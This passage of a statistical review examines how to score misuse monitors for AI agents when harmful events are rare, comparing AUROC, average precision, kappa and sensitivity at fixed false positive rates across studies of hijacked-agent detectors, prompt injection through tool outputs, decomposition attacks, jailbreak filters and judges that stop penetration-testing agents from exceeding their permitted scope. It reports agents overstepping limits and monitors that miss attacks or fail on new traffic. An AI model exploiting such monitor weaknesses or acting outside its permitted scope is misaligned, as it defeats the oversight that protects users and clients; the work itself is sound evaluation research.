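Davis and Goadrich built a similar example with 20 events and 2,000 harmless cases. One detector had an AUROC of 0.813 and an average precision of 0.514, while the other had a higher AUROC, 0.875, but an average precision of 0.038. The first detector had the higher average precision because it ranked more than half of the events near the top. Saito and Rehmsmeier found a comparable reversal when they re-tested five tools for finding microRNA genes in a worm's genome, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates. The tool with the best AUROC, 0.886, had an average precision of 0.054, while another with an AUROC of 0.772 had 0.106. Random scores would have given an average precision of 0.008, so both tools were useful but far weaker than one would expect from their AUROCs.

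Results like these encouraged a general rule that average precision is the better score for unbalanced data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rule is wrong. They compare how much each score rises when a detector corrects a single mistake by swapping an event with the harmless case ranked just above it. In the running example, any such swap raises AUROC by about one ten-millionth. Average precision rises by 0.005 if the event moves from second place to first, but by less than a millionth if it moves up one place from the bottom of the monitor's 1,094 flagged sessions. The choice between the scores therefore depends on which mistakes matter, which can't be determined from rarity alone.

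McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody knows how a detector will be used, or when misses are much worse than false alarms, as in cancer screening. They recommend average precision when false alarms are worse than misses, for example when a laboratory can test only the most promising drug candidates. They also prove that, under certain conditions, improving average precision favours groups in which events are more common. In one of their simulations, with base rates of 5% and 1% in two groups, selecting for average precision worsened the ranking within the rarer-event group. The effect on four real datasets was mild, and the results were mixed where the groups' base rates were similar.

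Their search of the literature found 424 papers that repeated the general rule, 167 of them without a citation. The most cited source for it was a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who recommend looking at the precision-recall curve but never say that the area under it is a better score than AUROC. This narrows the disagreement to the use of the area as a score. An operator can read the result at a chosen threshold off the curve, but the area combines that result with those at many other thresholds.

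A team that has time to read only 1,000 alerts should compare misuse monitors by their sensitivity at 1,000 alerts, even if it considers misses terrible. The advice to use AUROC when misses are serious rests on the assumption that the operator will set a low threshold to avoid them. This team gains nothing from a better ranking below the top 1,000 alerts.

### Rare events or few events?

AUROC itself might also be unreliable when events are rare. Minus and colleagues tested this with simulations based on records of about 3.1 million mental health visits. They generated datasets of 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits with event rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, trained three kinds of model, and repeated each scenario 2,500 times. They then compared each training sample's cross-validated AUROC (estimated by testing on parts of the data left out of training) with the models' average AUROC on 1.6 million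 new visits.

The error depended on the number of events, regardless of the event rate. With about 1,837 events, the bias had almost disappeared and confidence intervals based on the standard formula were about as reliable as they should be. Sensitivity likewise depended on the number of events, and specificity on the number of non-events. Estimates of precision and F1 also depended on the event rate.

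The figure of 1,837 events comes from one simulated scenario, 100,000 visits at the highest event rate, and the next smaller scenarios had only about half as many events, so it is not a general minimum. The simulations also retrained the models on every sample, so some of the trouble with few events came from training, which isn't a problem for an evaluator testing a finished monitor.

An AUROC estimate can be stable and still show little about how many events a detector catches. In *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes*, Adhikari, Normand and colleagues (2021) predicted deaths after heart valve surgery using models that had false positive rates below 1% but caught fewer than 7% of the deaths. In their simulations, sensitivity could be low even when AUROC was above 0.90.

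### Sensitivity at a fixed low false positive rate

Reporting sensitivity at a fixed false positive rate avoids averaging over useless thresholds. This is now common in research on *membership inference*, where an attacker tries to determine whether an example was in a model's training data. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued for it in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, using a simple attack that guesses "member" when the model's error on an example is small. Against an image classifier, the attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set. But it did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no members.

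Carlini and colleagues recommend quoting sensitivity at a low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and drawing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which give the range from 0.01% to 0.1% as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. They prefer this to precision because the share of members in a population is often unknown. *LeakBoost* (2026) calls sensitivity at a low false positive rate the convention in recent work and adds a partial AUROC, the area under only the low end of the curve.

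These reasons apply only partly to monitors. A missed example matters little to someone extracting training data, but a missed misuse session may do serious harm. The false positive rate at which to quote a monitor's results also depends on the base rate. When one session in a thousand is harmful, results quoted only at a 1% false positive rate are of little use to a team that wants most alerts to be true.

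AUROC is also used to evaluate *activation probes*, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes text. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains that probes are appealing as misuse monitors because they need little extra computation. They reuse computations the model has already made, so no other model has to read the full text. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to recognise spam emails and also tested them on text messages. When they had only one to ten spam examples, adding many harmless emails to the training data raised AUROC on the text messages by 0.012 on average, but lowered sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate by 0.031. The differences are small, but choosing by AUROC would have meant picking the worse training method for a 1% false positive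 limit.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports larger gaps. A monitor that combined a probe with features of the text had an AUROC of 0.957 at recognising high-stakes requests, but caught only 64% of them at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%. In another test, which involved predicting whether a model would refuse a request, Gao retrained a probe for the low end of the ROC curve after seeing the test results. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, while sensitivity at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81% with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting reduced sensitivity from 72% to 57%. The experiment shows that AUROC and sensitivity at a chosen threshold can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't provide a dependable training method.

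Some monitors can't reach a low false positive rate because they give many sessions the same score. If a monitor rates suspicion from 1 to 10 and gives 3% of harmless sessions a 10, its false positive rate will be at least 3% unless it flags nothing. Pramod and colleagues report results for such monitors at the lowest false positive rate they can reach and mark them as exceptions.

### Average precision at a stated base rate

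Readers who prefer precision can have it recalculated for the base rate they expect. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, multiply the false alarms by the factor by which harmless cases would become more common relative to events. If π is the base rate in the test set and π₀ the one of interest, then

$$\text{precision at } \pi_0 = \frac{TP}{TP + \dfrac{\pi(1-\pi_0)}{\pi_0(1-\pi)}\,FP}$$

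where TP is the number of true alerts and FP the number of false alarms. On 500 harmful and 500 harmless sessions, the running monitor has 475 true alerts and 5 false alarms. For a base rate of 0.1% the factor is 999, so precision is 475/(475 + 4,995), or 8.7%, as on the deployed traffic. Doing this at every event's score and averaging gives average precision at the stated base rate. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on interpreting language models, corrects F1 in the same way.

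Siblini and colleagues checked the formula on credit card fraud data by randomly removing cases until the base rate reached the desired value. Averages over 1,000 such samples were very close to the formula's results. They advise choosing a realistic reference base rate, or the lowest plausible one to prepare for the worst case. A reference rate of 50% would defeat the purpose, because on four very unbalanced datasets it made the precision-based scores rank models more like AUROC than like the original scores.

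The correction also magnifies chance errors. If the balanced test had produced 3 false alarms instead of 5, the estimated precision would be 14%, and with 8 it would be 6%. Average precision has a further weakness on small test sets, because any event that outscores all 500 harmless cases gets a precision of 100% at every base rate, although some of the 99,900 harmless sessions in live traffic might well outscore it.

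### Why the threshold needs its own data

If developers set the threshold just above the highest score among their 500 harmless test sessions, the monitor will have no false alarms and perfect precision on the test set. But a new harmless session from the same source has a 1 in 501 chance of outscoring all 500, so the developers should expect about 200 false alarms in 99,900 harmless sessions. With that many, at most a third of the alerts could be true, even if the monitor caught all 100 events.

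When developers fit the threshold to chance patterns in the test set, the measured result overstates the detector's performance. The same happens, but is harder to notice, when they try many thresholds on the test set and report the one with the best F1 or kappa. Davis and Goadrich therefore advise choosing thresholds on a separate tuning set and using the test set only to measure the result.

Developers can set a threshold for a chosen false positive rate using only harmless sessions, which are plentiful. Pramod and colleagues set their thresholds this way. According to Gao, 95% confidence that the true rate is below a limit α requires at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) independent harmless cases, rounded up. The formula gives 59 cases for a limit of 5% and 2,995 for 0.1%. With only the minimum number of cases, the threshold has to be as high as the top score among them, which may reduce sensitivity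 considerably.

Choosing a threshold on separate data helps only if those data resemble the traffic the monitor will face. When Gao tested probes on AI agents, thresholds chosen on separate cases to keep the false-alarm rate below 10% gave rates of 18.7% to 20% on the test cases. For one probe, Gao calculated that an excess this large would occur by chance only about twice in a thousand times if both sets of cases had come from the same source.

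## How do monitors of AI systems score when events are made rare?

When researchers make events rare, AI monitors can keep their sensitivity, but most of their alerts become false alarms. At an attack rate of 2%, most hijacked-agent detectors that catch roughly 70% to 90% of attacks have a precision between 5% and 32%. The rate of serious misuse in ordinary traffic is probably far below 2%.

### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

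Abbasi and colleagues varied the share of attacks in two public benchmarks because none of the eleven evaluations they audited had done so. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic agent sessions in five settings, including email, banking and coding, and AgentDojo contains recorded runs by commercial models. Each detector reads the record of a finished session, and an alert sends the session to an analyst.

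One of the detectors is a logistic regression that uses the names of the tools the agent called and ten simple features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. Its threshold was set to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data. On a test pool of 831 attacked and 825 harmless AgentDrift sessions, it had an AUROC of 0.879, a sensitivity of 77.1% and a false positive rate of 19.2%. About 80% of its alerts on that pool were true.

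At an attack rate of 2%, the same error rates give a precision of 7.6%. Of 1,000 sessions, 20 would be hijacked. The detector would catch about 15 of them and raise about 188 false alarms. At an attack rate of 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%.

Abbasi and colleagues don't report how well this detector agrees with the reference labels in terms of kappa, but it follows from the error rates. Youden's J is 0.771 − 0.192, or 0.579, so kappa is about 0.58 on the nearly balanced pool. At a 2% attack rate the flag rate is 0.204, and

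$$\kappa = \frac{2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 \times 0.579}{0.02 + 0.204 - 2 \times 0.02 \times 0.204} \approx 0.11$$

The table gives results for this detector and five others on AgentDrift, with kappa calculated in the same way. AlignmentCheck appears twice because the researchers ran it with two language models.

| Detector | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions | Kappa at 2% |
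|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, behaviour only | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 | 0.07 |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 | 0.11 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 | 0.33 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 | 0.10 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 | 0.07 |
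| Word-frequency model | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 | 0.86 |

The neural network catches fewer attacks than any other detector here, but its precision is three times that of the better logistic regression because it raises less than a quarter as many false alarms. AlignmentCheck with Claude catches the most attacks but is tied for the lowest precision.

The word-frequency model seems to have learned traces of how the AgentDrift data were generated, so it is probably not a real exception. For example, the token "2026" appears in 74% of the benign training sessions, 5% of the attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. The same model's AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

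The results also bear on the dispute over average precision. AlignmentCheck with Llama can give each session a graded score as well as a yes-or-no verdict. At a 2% attack rate, the average precision of that score is 0.089, compared with 0.232 for the better logistic regression. But at thresholds chosen in the same way for both, AlignmentCheck has almost the same sensitivity (76.9%) and a slightly lower false positive rate (17.3%), so its precision is slightly higher, at 8.3%. The logistic regression must be better at the very top of its ranking, which would help a team that could review only a few sessions, but not a team using these thresholds.

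### One monitor, two underlying models

AlignmentCheck uses an existing language model to judge the agent's actions, so it doesn't need training on either benchmark. On AgentDojo, its AUROC was similar with Llama (0.930) and Claude (0.934), but the two versions perform quite differently under AlignmentCheck's released rule, where one suspicious step is enough for a flag.

| Version on AgentDojo | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 2% (95% interval) | Kappa at 2% |
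|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Llama 3.3 70B | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% (7.1% to 14.1%) | 0.14 |
| With Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% (20.3% to 59.1%) | 0.46 |

With Claude, the monitor misses slightly more attacks but raises less than a quarter as many false alarms. The precision estimate is rough, partly because the test had only 392 benign sessions and Claude flagged about 15 of them. Some of those flags came from refusals to answer, because the released rule treats an unreadable answer as suspicious. Leaving out the refusals lowers the false positive rate from 3.8% to 2.8%.

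On AgentDrift the order is reversed, with Claude wrongly flagging 31.3% of harmless sessions and Llama 22.1%. The results therefore show that a precision measured on one kind of traffic may be several times too high for another, but not that either model is generally better for this job. Llama may have had an unfair advantage on AgentDrift, because a Llama model generated those sessions. The AgentDojo results could overstate both versions' performance, since Meta, which released AlignmentCheck, had evaluated the prompt on that benchmark.

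Abbasi and colleagues report one kappa, 0.69, which measures how well the two versions agree with each other. It can't measure how often they are right, because two monitors that make the same mistakes would also agree.

### How hard negatives change precision

AgentDrift's harmless sessions include hard negatives, which made up 27% of the harmless sessions in the test pool. The better logistic regression flagged 11.8% of the ordinary benign sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. A detector's overall false positive rate is a weighted average of such rates,

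$$f = (1 - h)\,f_{\text{ordinary}} + h\,f_{\text{hard}}$$

where *h* is the share of harmless sessions that are hard negatives. With an attack rate of 2% and the same threshold throughout, precision is 11.7% if all the harmless sessions are ordinary, 7.6% with the mix in the test pool, and 3.9% if all of them are hard negatives. Starting from ordinary sessions, the attack rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.6% to reduce precision as much.

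Hard negatives can cause a large share of false alarms even when they are a small share of harmless sessions. Suppose 5% of harmless sessions are hard negatives, and the monitor in the running example flags 10% of them and 0.5% of the other harmless sessions. It then raises 974 false alarms, about half of them from hard negatives. If hard negatives double to 10% of harmless sessions, perhaps because a hospital and a security company have become customers, false alarms rise to about 1,450. Precision falls from 8.9% to 6.2%, although neither the monitor nor the number of harmful sessions has changed.

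Which cases are hard depends on what the monitor judges. In one part of the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, an attacker plants an instruction in the output of a tool. A session is harmful if the agent obeys the instruction and harmless if the agent ignores it and finishes the user's task, so even the harmless sessions contain the text of an attack. A monitor that judged the intent of the whole conversation had a false positive rate of at least 63% unless it flagged nothing. A monitor that saw the same conversation but judged only the agent's current action caught 99.7% of the harmful sessions with a false positive rate of at most 10%.

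Judging actions didn't entirely solve the problem. The researchers also built 1,644 sessions in which an agent starts on a harmful request and then refuses to continue. In some, the agent refuses at the first harmful step, so it never does anything harmful. With most of the underlying models, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these sessions, at thresholds meant to keep false alarms on benign sessions to 10%, apparently because the requests sounded harmful.

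Whether these flags are errors depends on what counts as an event. Pramod and colleagues count them as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful, but a company that wants to find users who attempt misuse might well count them as true alerts. The same question arises for failed hijacks. AlignmentCheck flagged 21% of 4,987 AgentDojo sessions with unsuccessful attacks when it used Llama, and 6% when it used Claude. All those flags are false positives if the goal is to detect damage, but not if it is to detect attackers.

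The most extreme hard-negative result comes from the *BELLS Leaderboard*, a comparison of commercial filters and general language models by the French AI safety organisation CeSIA. It includes *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, in both harmful and harmless versions. The filter LLM Guard flagged about 80% of the harmful jailbreaks and 80% of the harmless ones, so its J on these prompts is about zero and a flag doesn't indicate whether the request is harmful. It flagged 0.2% of harmful requests asked plainly, so it seems to detect the form of a jailbreak and ignore the content.

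Other systems did better but had the same difficulty. GPT-4's detection rate was 83 percentage points higher on harmful prompts than on benign ones when the prompts were worded plainly, and 54 points higher when they were written as jailbreaks. For NVIDIA's filter, NeMo, the gap shrank from 68 points to 7. Ordinary users rarely put a harmless question into a jailbreak, so wrongly flagging such prompts may add few false alarms in practice. Harmless questions about dangerous subjects, such as a nurse asking about overdoses, are a more realistic source of false alarms.

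### When the false positive rate itself changes

Recalculating precision for a lower base rate assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In the hijacked-agent study, they often didn't.

Agents often get new tools, so Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of tool names from detectors that had learned from them. The neural network flagged 4.5% of harmless AgentDrift sessions with all names visible and 73.7% with none visible. Even if it caught every hijack with the names hidden, its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 2.7%, down from 23.8%. The logistic regression's false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7%. The increases came mainly from how the detectors handled tools they had never seen in training. Hiding some tool names at random during training largely fixed this for the neural network, keeping its false positive rate between 5% and 7%.

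Detectors trained on AgentDrift did worse on a new benchmark, AgentDojo, where all of them had an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.52. The better logistic regression flagged 22.4% of benign AgentDojo sessions and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its precision would about equal the base rate and its kappa would be about zero. At a 2% attack rate, the precision calculated from its AgentDrift error rates would be 7.6%, nearly four times the figure for AgentDojo.

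The two benchmarks differ in many ways, including what counts as a successful attack, so the study can't show which difference caused the failure. Still, the failure suggests that a low-base-rate calculation from a single benchmark gives a best-case estimate.

### Unethical plans at an assumed base rate of 8%

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to a harder task. A monitor must predict whether a plan will end in something unethical from its early steps, each defensible on its own. In one example, steps such as revising the scoring rules for university admissions lead up to favouring particular candidates. The benchmark has 1,000 paired plans, ethical and unethical, in five areas of life. Its main score is F1 on this balanced data, but it also reports the miss rate and the precision at an assumed base rate of 8%.

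| Model | F1 on balanced data | Miss rate | Precision at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.839 | 13.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.815 | 30.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, without reasoning | 0.796 | 26.8% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 0.727 | 31.8% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 0.627 | 44.5% | 82.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.588 | 52.3% | 87.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.455 | 62.1% | 89.6% |

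Gemma3-27B has the highest F1 in the table and the lowest precision, at 8%. F1 on balanced data hides the low precision because there is only one harmless plan for each harmful one, so false alarms lower the score only slightly.

Qwen3-0.6B without reasoning, a very small model, had an F1 of 0.667 in all five areas. A monitor that flags everything gets exactly this score on balanced data, since its sensitivity is 1 and its precision is one half, so the model probably flagged nearly everything. Its F1 is still higher than that of gpt-oss-120B, which misses most of the unethical plans. But at a base rate of 8%, about nine in ten of gpt-oss-120B's flags are correct, compared with 8% for a monitor that flags everything.

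The choice of base rate also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that reasoning before answering makes models worse at this task. This seems correct for Qwen3-30B, because reasoning raised its miss rate from 27% to 52% and hardly changed its precision. The case is less clear for Qwen3-8B. If 80 of 1,000 plans were unethical, then going by the table, reasoning would make the model miss about 10 more of them but cut false alarms from 68 to about 9. Reasoning therefore helps if a miss is as bad as three false alarms, but not if it is as bad as ten.

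*PreAct-Bench* calls a monitor informative if it misses no more than 25% of unethical plans and has a precision of at least 70%. No model in the table meets both thresholds on average, but GPT-5.4 meets both on the academic plans, where it missed 22% of the unethical ones.

The 8% comes from published studies of chatbot conversations, where it is the approximate share of *user queries* that are malicious. According to a footnote, it is the closest available proxy for the rate at which AI models misbehave, not a measurement of that rate. The benchmark also counts whole plans rather than queries. If unethical plans made up 0.1% of cases and the error rates stayed the same, Qwen3-30B's precision without reasoning would fall from 89% to roughly 9%, and Gemma's from 35% to less than 1%.

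GPT-5.4's precision would stay at 100% in this calculation because the model raised no false alarms. But the benchmark has at most 1,000 ethical plans, so a model that wrongly flags one in a thousand could easily flag none of them by luck. At a base rate of 0.1%, that false-alarm rate would reduce precision to about 41%.

### Scope violations at their natural rate

All the precisions so far come from recalculating results for an assumed base rate. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured precision directly. It studied agents that test the security of computer systems and must stay within limits set by the client. For example, an agent might have permission to attack one server but not another. A monitor, or judge, reads each action the agent proposes and can stop it before it happens.

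Caldwell and colleagues collected 100 sessions with 4,897 proposed actions, and five professional penetration testers labelled every action. The majority label served as the reference, and it classed 7.7% of the actions as violations. The researchers did not add violations, because a higher rate would have made precision unrepresentative. However, they had designed the tasks to tempt agents out of bounds, so 7.7% is the natural rate only for tasks like these.

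The study used eight models as judges and varied how much each judge saw. The table shows four of the forty combinations. The last two columns are calculated from the published sensitivity, precision and base rate.

| Judge and what it saw besides a fixed policy and the proposed action | Sensitivity | Precision | Flag rate | False positive rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, whole session so far | 86% | 53% | 12.6% | 6.4% | 0.62 |
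| Claude Opus 4.8, user's request | 94% | 39% | 18.8% | 12.5% | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, user's request | 91% | 28% | 24.6% | 19.1% | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, nothing more | 2% | 55% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.03 |

Without the user's request, Opus has no information about which systems are off limits. It then flags almost nothing, which makes it useless despite having the best precision in the table.

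Of the monitors in these studies, Haiku comes closest to combining high sensitivity with low kappa on data in their natural proportions. It catches 91% of violations, but its kappa with the experts' labels is 0.36. On a balanced set with the same error rates, its kappa would be 0.72. None of the monitor evaluations discussed here reports such a kappa. The 0.36 is calculated from published figures, as are the values near 0.1 for the hijacked-agent detectors, which also depend on an assumed attack rate. The clearest published case of a language model with high sensitivity and very low kappa is still the model by Yamoah and colleagues, which screens scientific papers and is not a monitor.

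Kappa between pairs of the expert testers ranged from 0.50 to 0.76, with an average of 0.64. Opus's kappa is just below that of the lowest pair, and GLM-5.2's is close to the average. The five testers disagreed about 11.9% of the actions, which is more than the 7.7% that counted as violations. Some of the judges' "false alarms" may therefore be actions that one or two testers would also have stopped.

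Caldwell and colleagues recommend Opus with the user's request when a violation would be unacceptable. To keep costs down, they recommend GLM-5.2 with the request and the list of earlier actions. This setup has a sensitivity of 87% and a precision of 50%. Per 1,000 actions, Opus stops about 5 more violations than GLM-5.2 and raises about 48 more false alarms, or nine for each extra violation stopped. The extra false alarms could be worthwhile in work where one wrong action can damage a client's systems.

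These rates are per action, however, and the average session has 49 actions, so Opus would wrongly interrupt an agent between five and six times per session, and GLM-5.2 about three times. If a person had to decide each case, the system would partly return to the human approval that the judges were meant to replace. Caldwell and colleagues warn that people who see too many approval requests start approving them without understanding them.

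Agents that nobody is tempting would presumably commit violations less often. If violations made up 0.1% of actions, Opus would have a precision of about 0.7% with the same error rates. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because many of the harmless actions in the test were near a forbidden boundary and so were probably harder than usual to tell apart from violations.

### Is a false positive rate of 10% low enough?

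Pramod and colleagues cap the false positive rate at 10% instead of using F1. They argue that reviewers' capacity determines the threshold in practice, so a limit on false alarms is more natural than a target for precision.

That seems right, but 10% is a very generous limit when misuse is rare. One of their best monitors catches 94.3% of *decomposition attacks*, in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. The table shows what would happen on 100,000 sessions if its false alarm rate were the full 10%.

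| Base rate | True alerts | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,430 | 9,000 | 51% |
| 2% | 1,886 | 9,800 | 16% |
| 1% | 943 | 9,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 94 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 9,999 | 0.1% |

Nearly one session in ten must be harmful for half of the monitor's alerts to be true. At a base rate of 0.1%, this monitor catches about as many harmful sessions as the monitor in the running example but raises ten times as many false alarms. Reviewing its alerts at five minutes each would take about 840 hours instead of 91.

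Pramod and colleagues recognise that most flagged sessions will be harmless when misuse is rare, and they don't treat this as a failure. But in their description of deployment, a flag ends the session, and cutting off one harmless session in ten would be unacceptable in a public service. They mention earlier work on untrusted AI agents that allowed reviewers to look at 2% of sessions. Flagging 2% of sessions would still limit precision to at most 5% at a base rate of 0.1%, because 100,000 sessions would produce 2,000 alerts but include only 100 harmful sessions.

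A 10% rate makes more sense for a cheap first check followed by a stricter one. The first check would clear about 90% of traffic and pass on nearly all the harmful sessions. For half of the remaining alerts to be true at a base rate of 0.1%, the second check could confirm only about 0.9% of the false alarms it received. That is about a tenth of the 8.6% allowed in the running example, so the cheaper first check requires a much stricter second one.

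It is also unclear how these monitors would perform at a lower limit on the false positive rate. A monitor that catches 94% of attacks at a 10% limit might catch 80% or 20% at a 0.1% limit. The benchmark has 583 benign sessions for decomposition attacks, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The sensitivity figures are also generous because they count a flag anywhere in the session. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the first flag came between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful task. The monitor that caught 94.3% of decomposition attacks flagged only 43.3% of them in that window at its best threshold for this measure. Most of the rest were flagged too early, often at preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag is nearly as good as one in the window for a reviewer who reads the session afterwards, but a system that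 ends sessions automatically may stop someone before there is good reason to.

### What the published figures leave out

The formula given earlier relates precision, sensitivity, the false positive rate and the base rate, so a reader who has any three can usually work out the fourth. The studies differ in which of these figures they report.

| Study | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Base rate | Precision |
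|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbasi and colleagues | yes | yes | assumed, 1% to 10% | yes |
| *PreAct-Bench* | yes, as miss rate | no | assumed, 8% | yes |
| Caldwell and colleagues | yes | no | measured, 7.7% | yes |
| Pramod and colleagues | yes | only as a limit of 10% | no | no |
| CeSIA | yes | yes | no | no |

The two that leave out only the false positive rate are easy to complete. For the others, the reader has to take a base rate from another source, and the result depends almost entirely on that choice. CeSIA found that GPT-4, when asked simply to classify prompts as harmful or benign, caught 86.6% of plainly worded harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1.5% of benign ones. At a base rate of 8%, those rates give a precision of 83%. Precision falls to 5.5% at a base rate of 0.1% and to 0.6% at 0.01%.

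CeSIA ranks systems by a single BELLS score, which makes the omission harder to notice. Half of the score depends on detection rates for harmful prompts and half on the false positive rate for ordinary benign prompts. The score is therefore much like balanced accuracy and has the same weakness when events are rare. NeMo flagged 18% of benign prompts, which would mean about 18,000 false alarms in the running example, yet CeSIA describes NeMo's performance as remarkably good.

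Companies that run monitors on live traffic could supply the missing base rates, but few figures are public. OpenAI's estimates for sensitive conversations give base rates for distress, not misuse, and Anthropic's counts of bans and appeals include none of the four figures.

The 8% in *PreAct-Bench* is the share of chatbot requests that are malicious, while the 7.7% in *ScopeJudge* is the rate of forbidden actions by agents under temptation, so the two figures don't confirm each other. Both are more than fifty times OpenAI's highest estimate for sensitive conversations, 0.15%. Malicious requests can be as minor as an insult, so an operator looking only for requests for help with weapons or malware should expect a much lower rate.

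## How can these scores be measured when events are scarce?

A team can measure a monitor's precision by reviewing its alerts. Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on missed events, which are in sessions nobody has read. Reading random sessions to find enough of them is rarely practical, so most published sensitivities come from staged events or small samples. When events are very rare, a labelling error rate of half a percent can make even a perfect detector look poor.

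### What a few events can show

The monitor in the running example catches 95 of 100 harmful sessions. If those 100 are a random sample of the harmful sessions it will monitor, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 0.89 to 0.98. Catching 19 of 20 gives the same estimate, 0.95, but the interval runs from 0.76 to 0.99, so the monitor might miss anywhere from about 1% to 24% of harmful sessions.

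These intervals use a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

$$\frac{\hat s + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat s(1-\hat s)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here ŝ is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of events, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, works badly with few events. If a detector catches 19 of 20 events, this formula gives an interval from 0.85 to 1.05, although sensitivity can't exceed 1.

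Only events count towards the sample size for sensitivity, so adding 10,000 harmless sessions to the test does not narrow the confidence interval. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.95 to within two percentage points either side takes about 460 events, or about 460,000 randomly sampled sessions at a base rate of 0.1%.

Estimating how often a rare event happens takes just as much data. In *SCARCE*, a method for estimating the probability of rare failures in AI systems, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) write that direct sampling needs about ten million samples to estimate a probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative error of 10%. Ten million samples contain about 100 such events, and the relative error is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of events.

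Some evaluations have far fewer events. Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, used a language model to extract legal citations from Italian tax-court judgments, then built a filter to remove citations the model had made up. Experts checked 264 citations from 50 judgments and found that 31 were made up. The filter had caught 29 of those 31, a sensitivity of 94% (Wilson interval 79% to 98%).

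Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the citations as independent, and citations from the same judgment may resemble each other. When Piccioli and colleagues estimated the share of made-up citations, they allowed for this by resampling whole judgments instead of single citations. They estimated a share of 11.7%, with an interval of 6.6% to 17.8%, while Wilson's formula would give 8.4% to 16.2%. The 264 citations therefore provide only about as much information as half that many independent ones. Misuse tests have the same problem if developers write hundreds of harmful sessions from a few templates, since a monitor that misses one session from a template will probably miss most of the others.

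### When there are no false alarms

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. It falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is an approximate 95% upper limit on the rate. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Gao's minimum numbers of harmless cases for setting a threshold come from the same calculation.

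For half of the running monitor's alerts to be true, its false positive rate would have to be below 0.095%. Showing that requires testing it on about 3,200 harmless cases without a false alarm. A single false alarm in n harmless cases raises the upper limit on the false positive rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The table gives the number of harmless cases needed at other base rates, again for a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.95.

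| Base rate | Highest permissible false positive rate | Harmless cases needed, with no false alarm | Harmless cases needed, with one false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.96% | 310 | 490 |
| 0.1% | 0.095% | 3,200 | 5,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095% | 32,000 | 50,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.00095% | 316,000 | 500,000 |

These numbers are minimums, and a good detector can easily fail such a test. Suppose a detector's true false positive rate is half the maximum allowed. Among 3,200 harmless cases, it will raise 1.5 false alarms on average and has only about a 22% chance of raising none. Developers who want a good detector to pass reliably therefore need a much larger test.

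The word-frequency model for detecting hijacked agents had an estimated precision of 100% at a 2% attack rate, but only because it raised no false alarms on 825 harmless sessions. Abbasi and colleagues calculate that its false positive rate could be as high as about 0.4%, so its precision could be as low as 77.1%. The rule of three gives a slightly less cautious lower limit of 81%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.4% would reduce precision to about 16%, so we could not tell from this test whether most alerts were true.

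### What reviewing the alerts leaves out

If reviewers read all 1,094 of the running monitor's alerts and find 95 harmful sessions, they know its precision. They can also closely estimate its false positive rate without reading any unflagged sessions. Almost all traffic is harmless, so dividing the 999 false alarms by all 100,000 sessions gives 0.999%, very close to the true rate of 1%.

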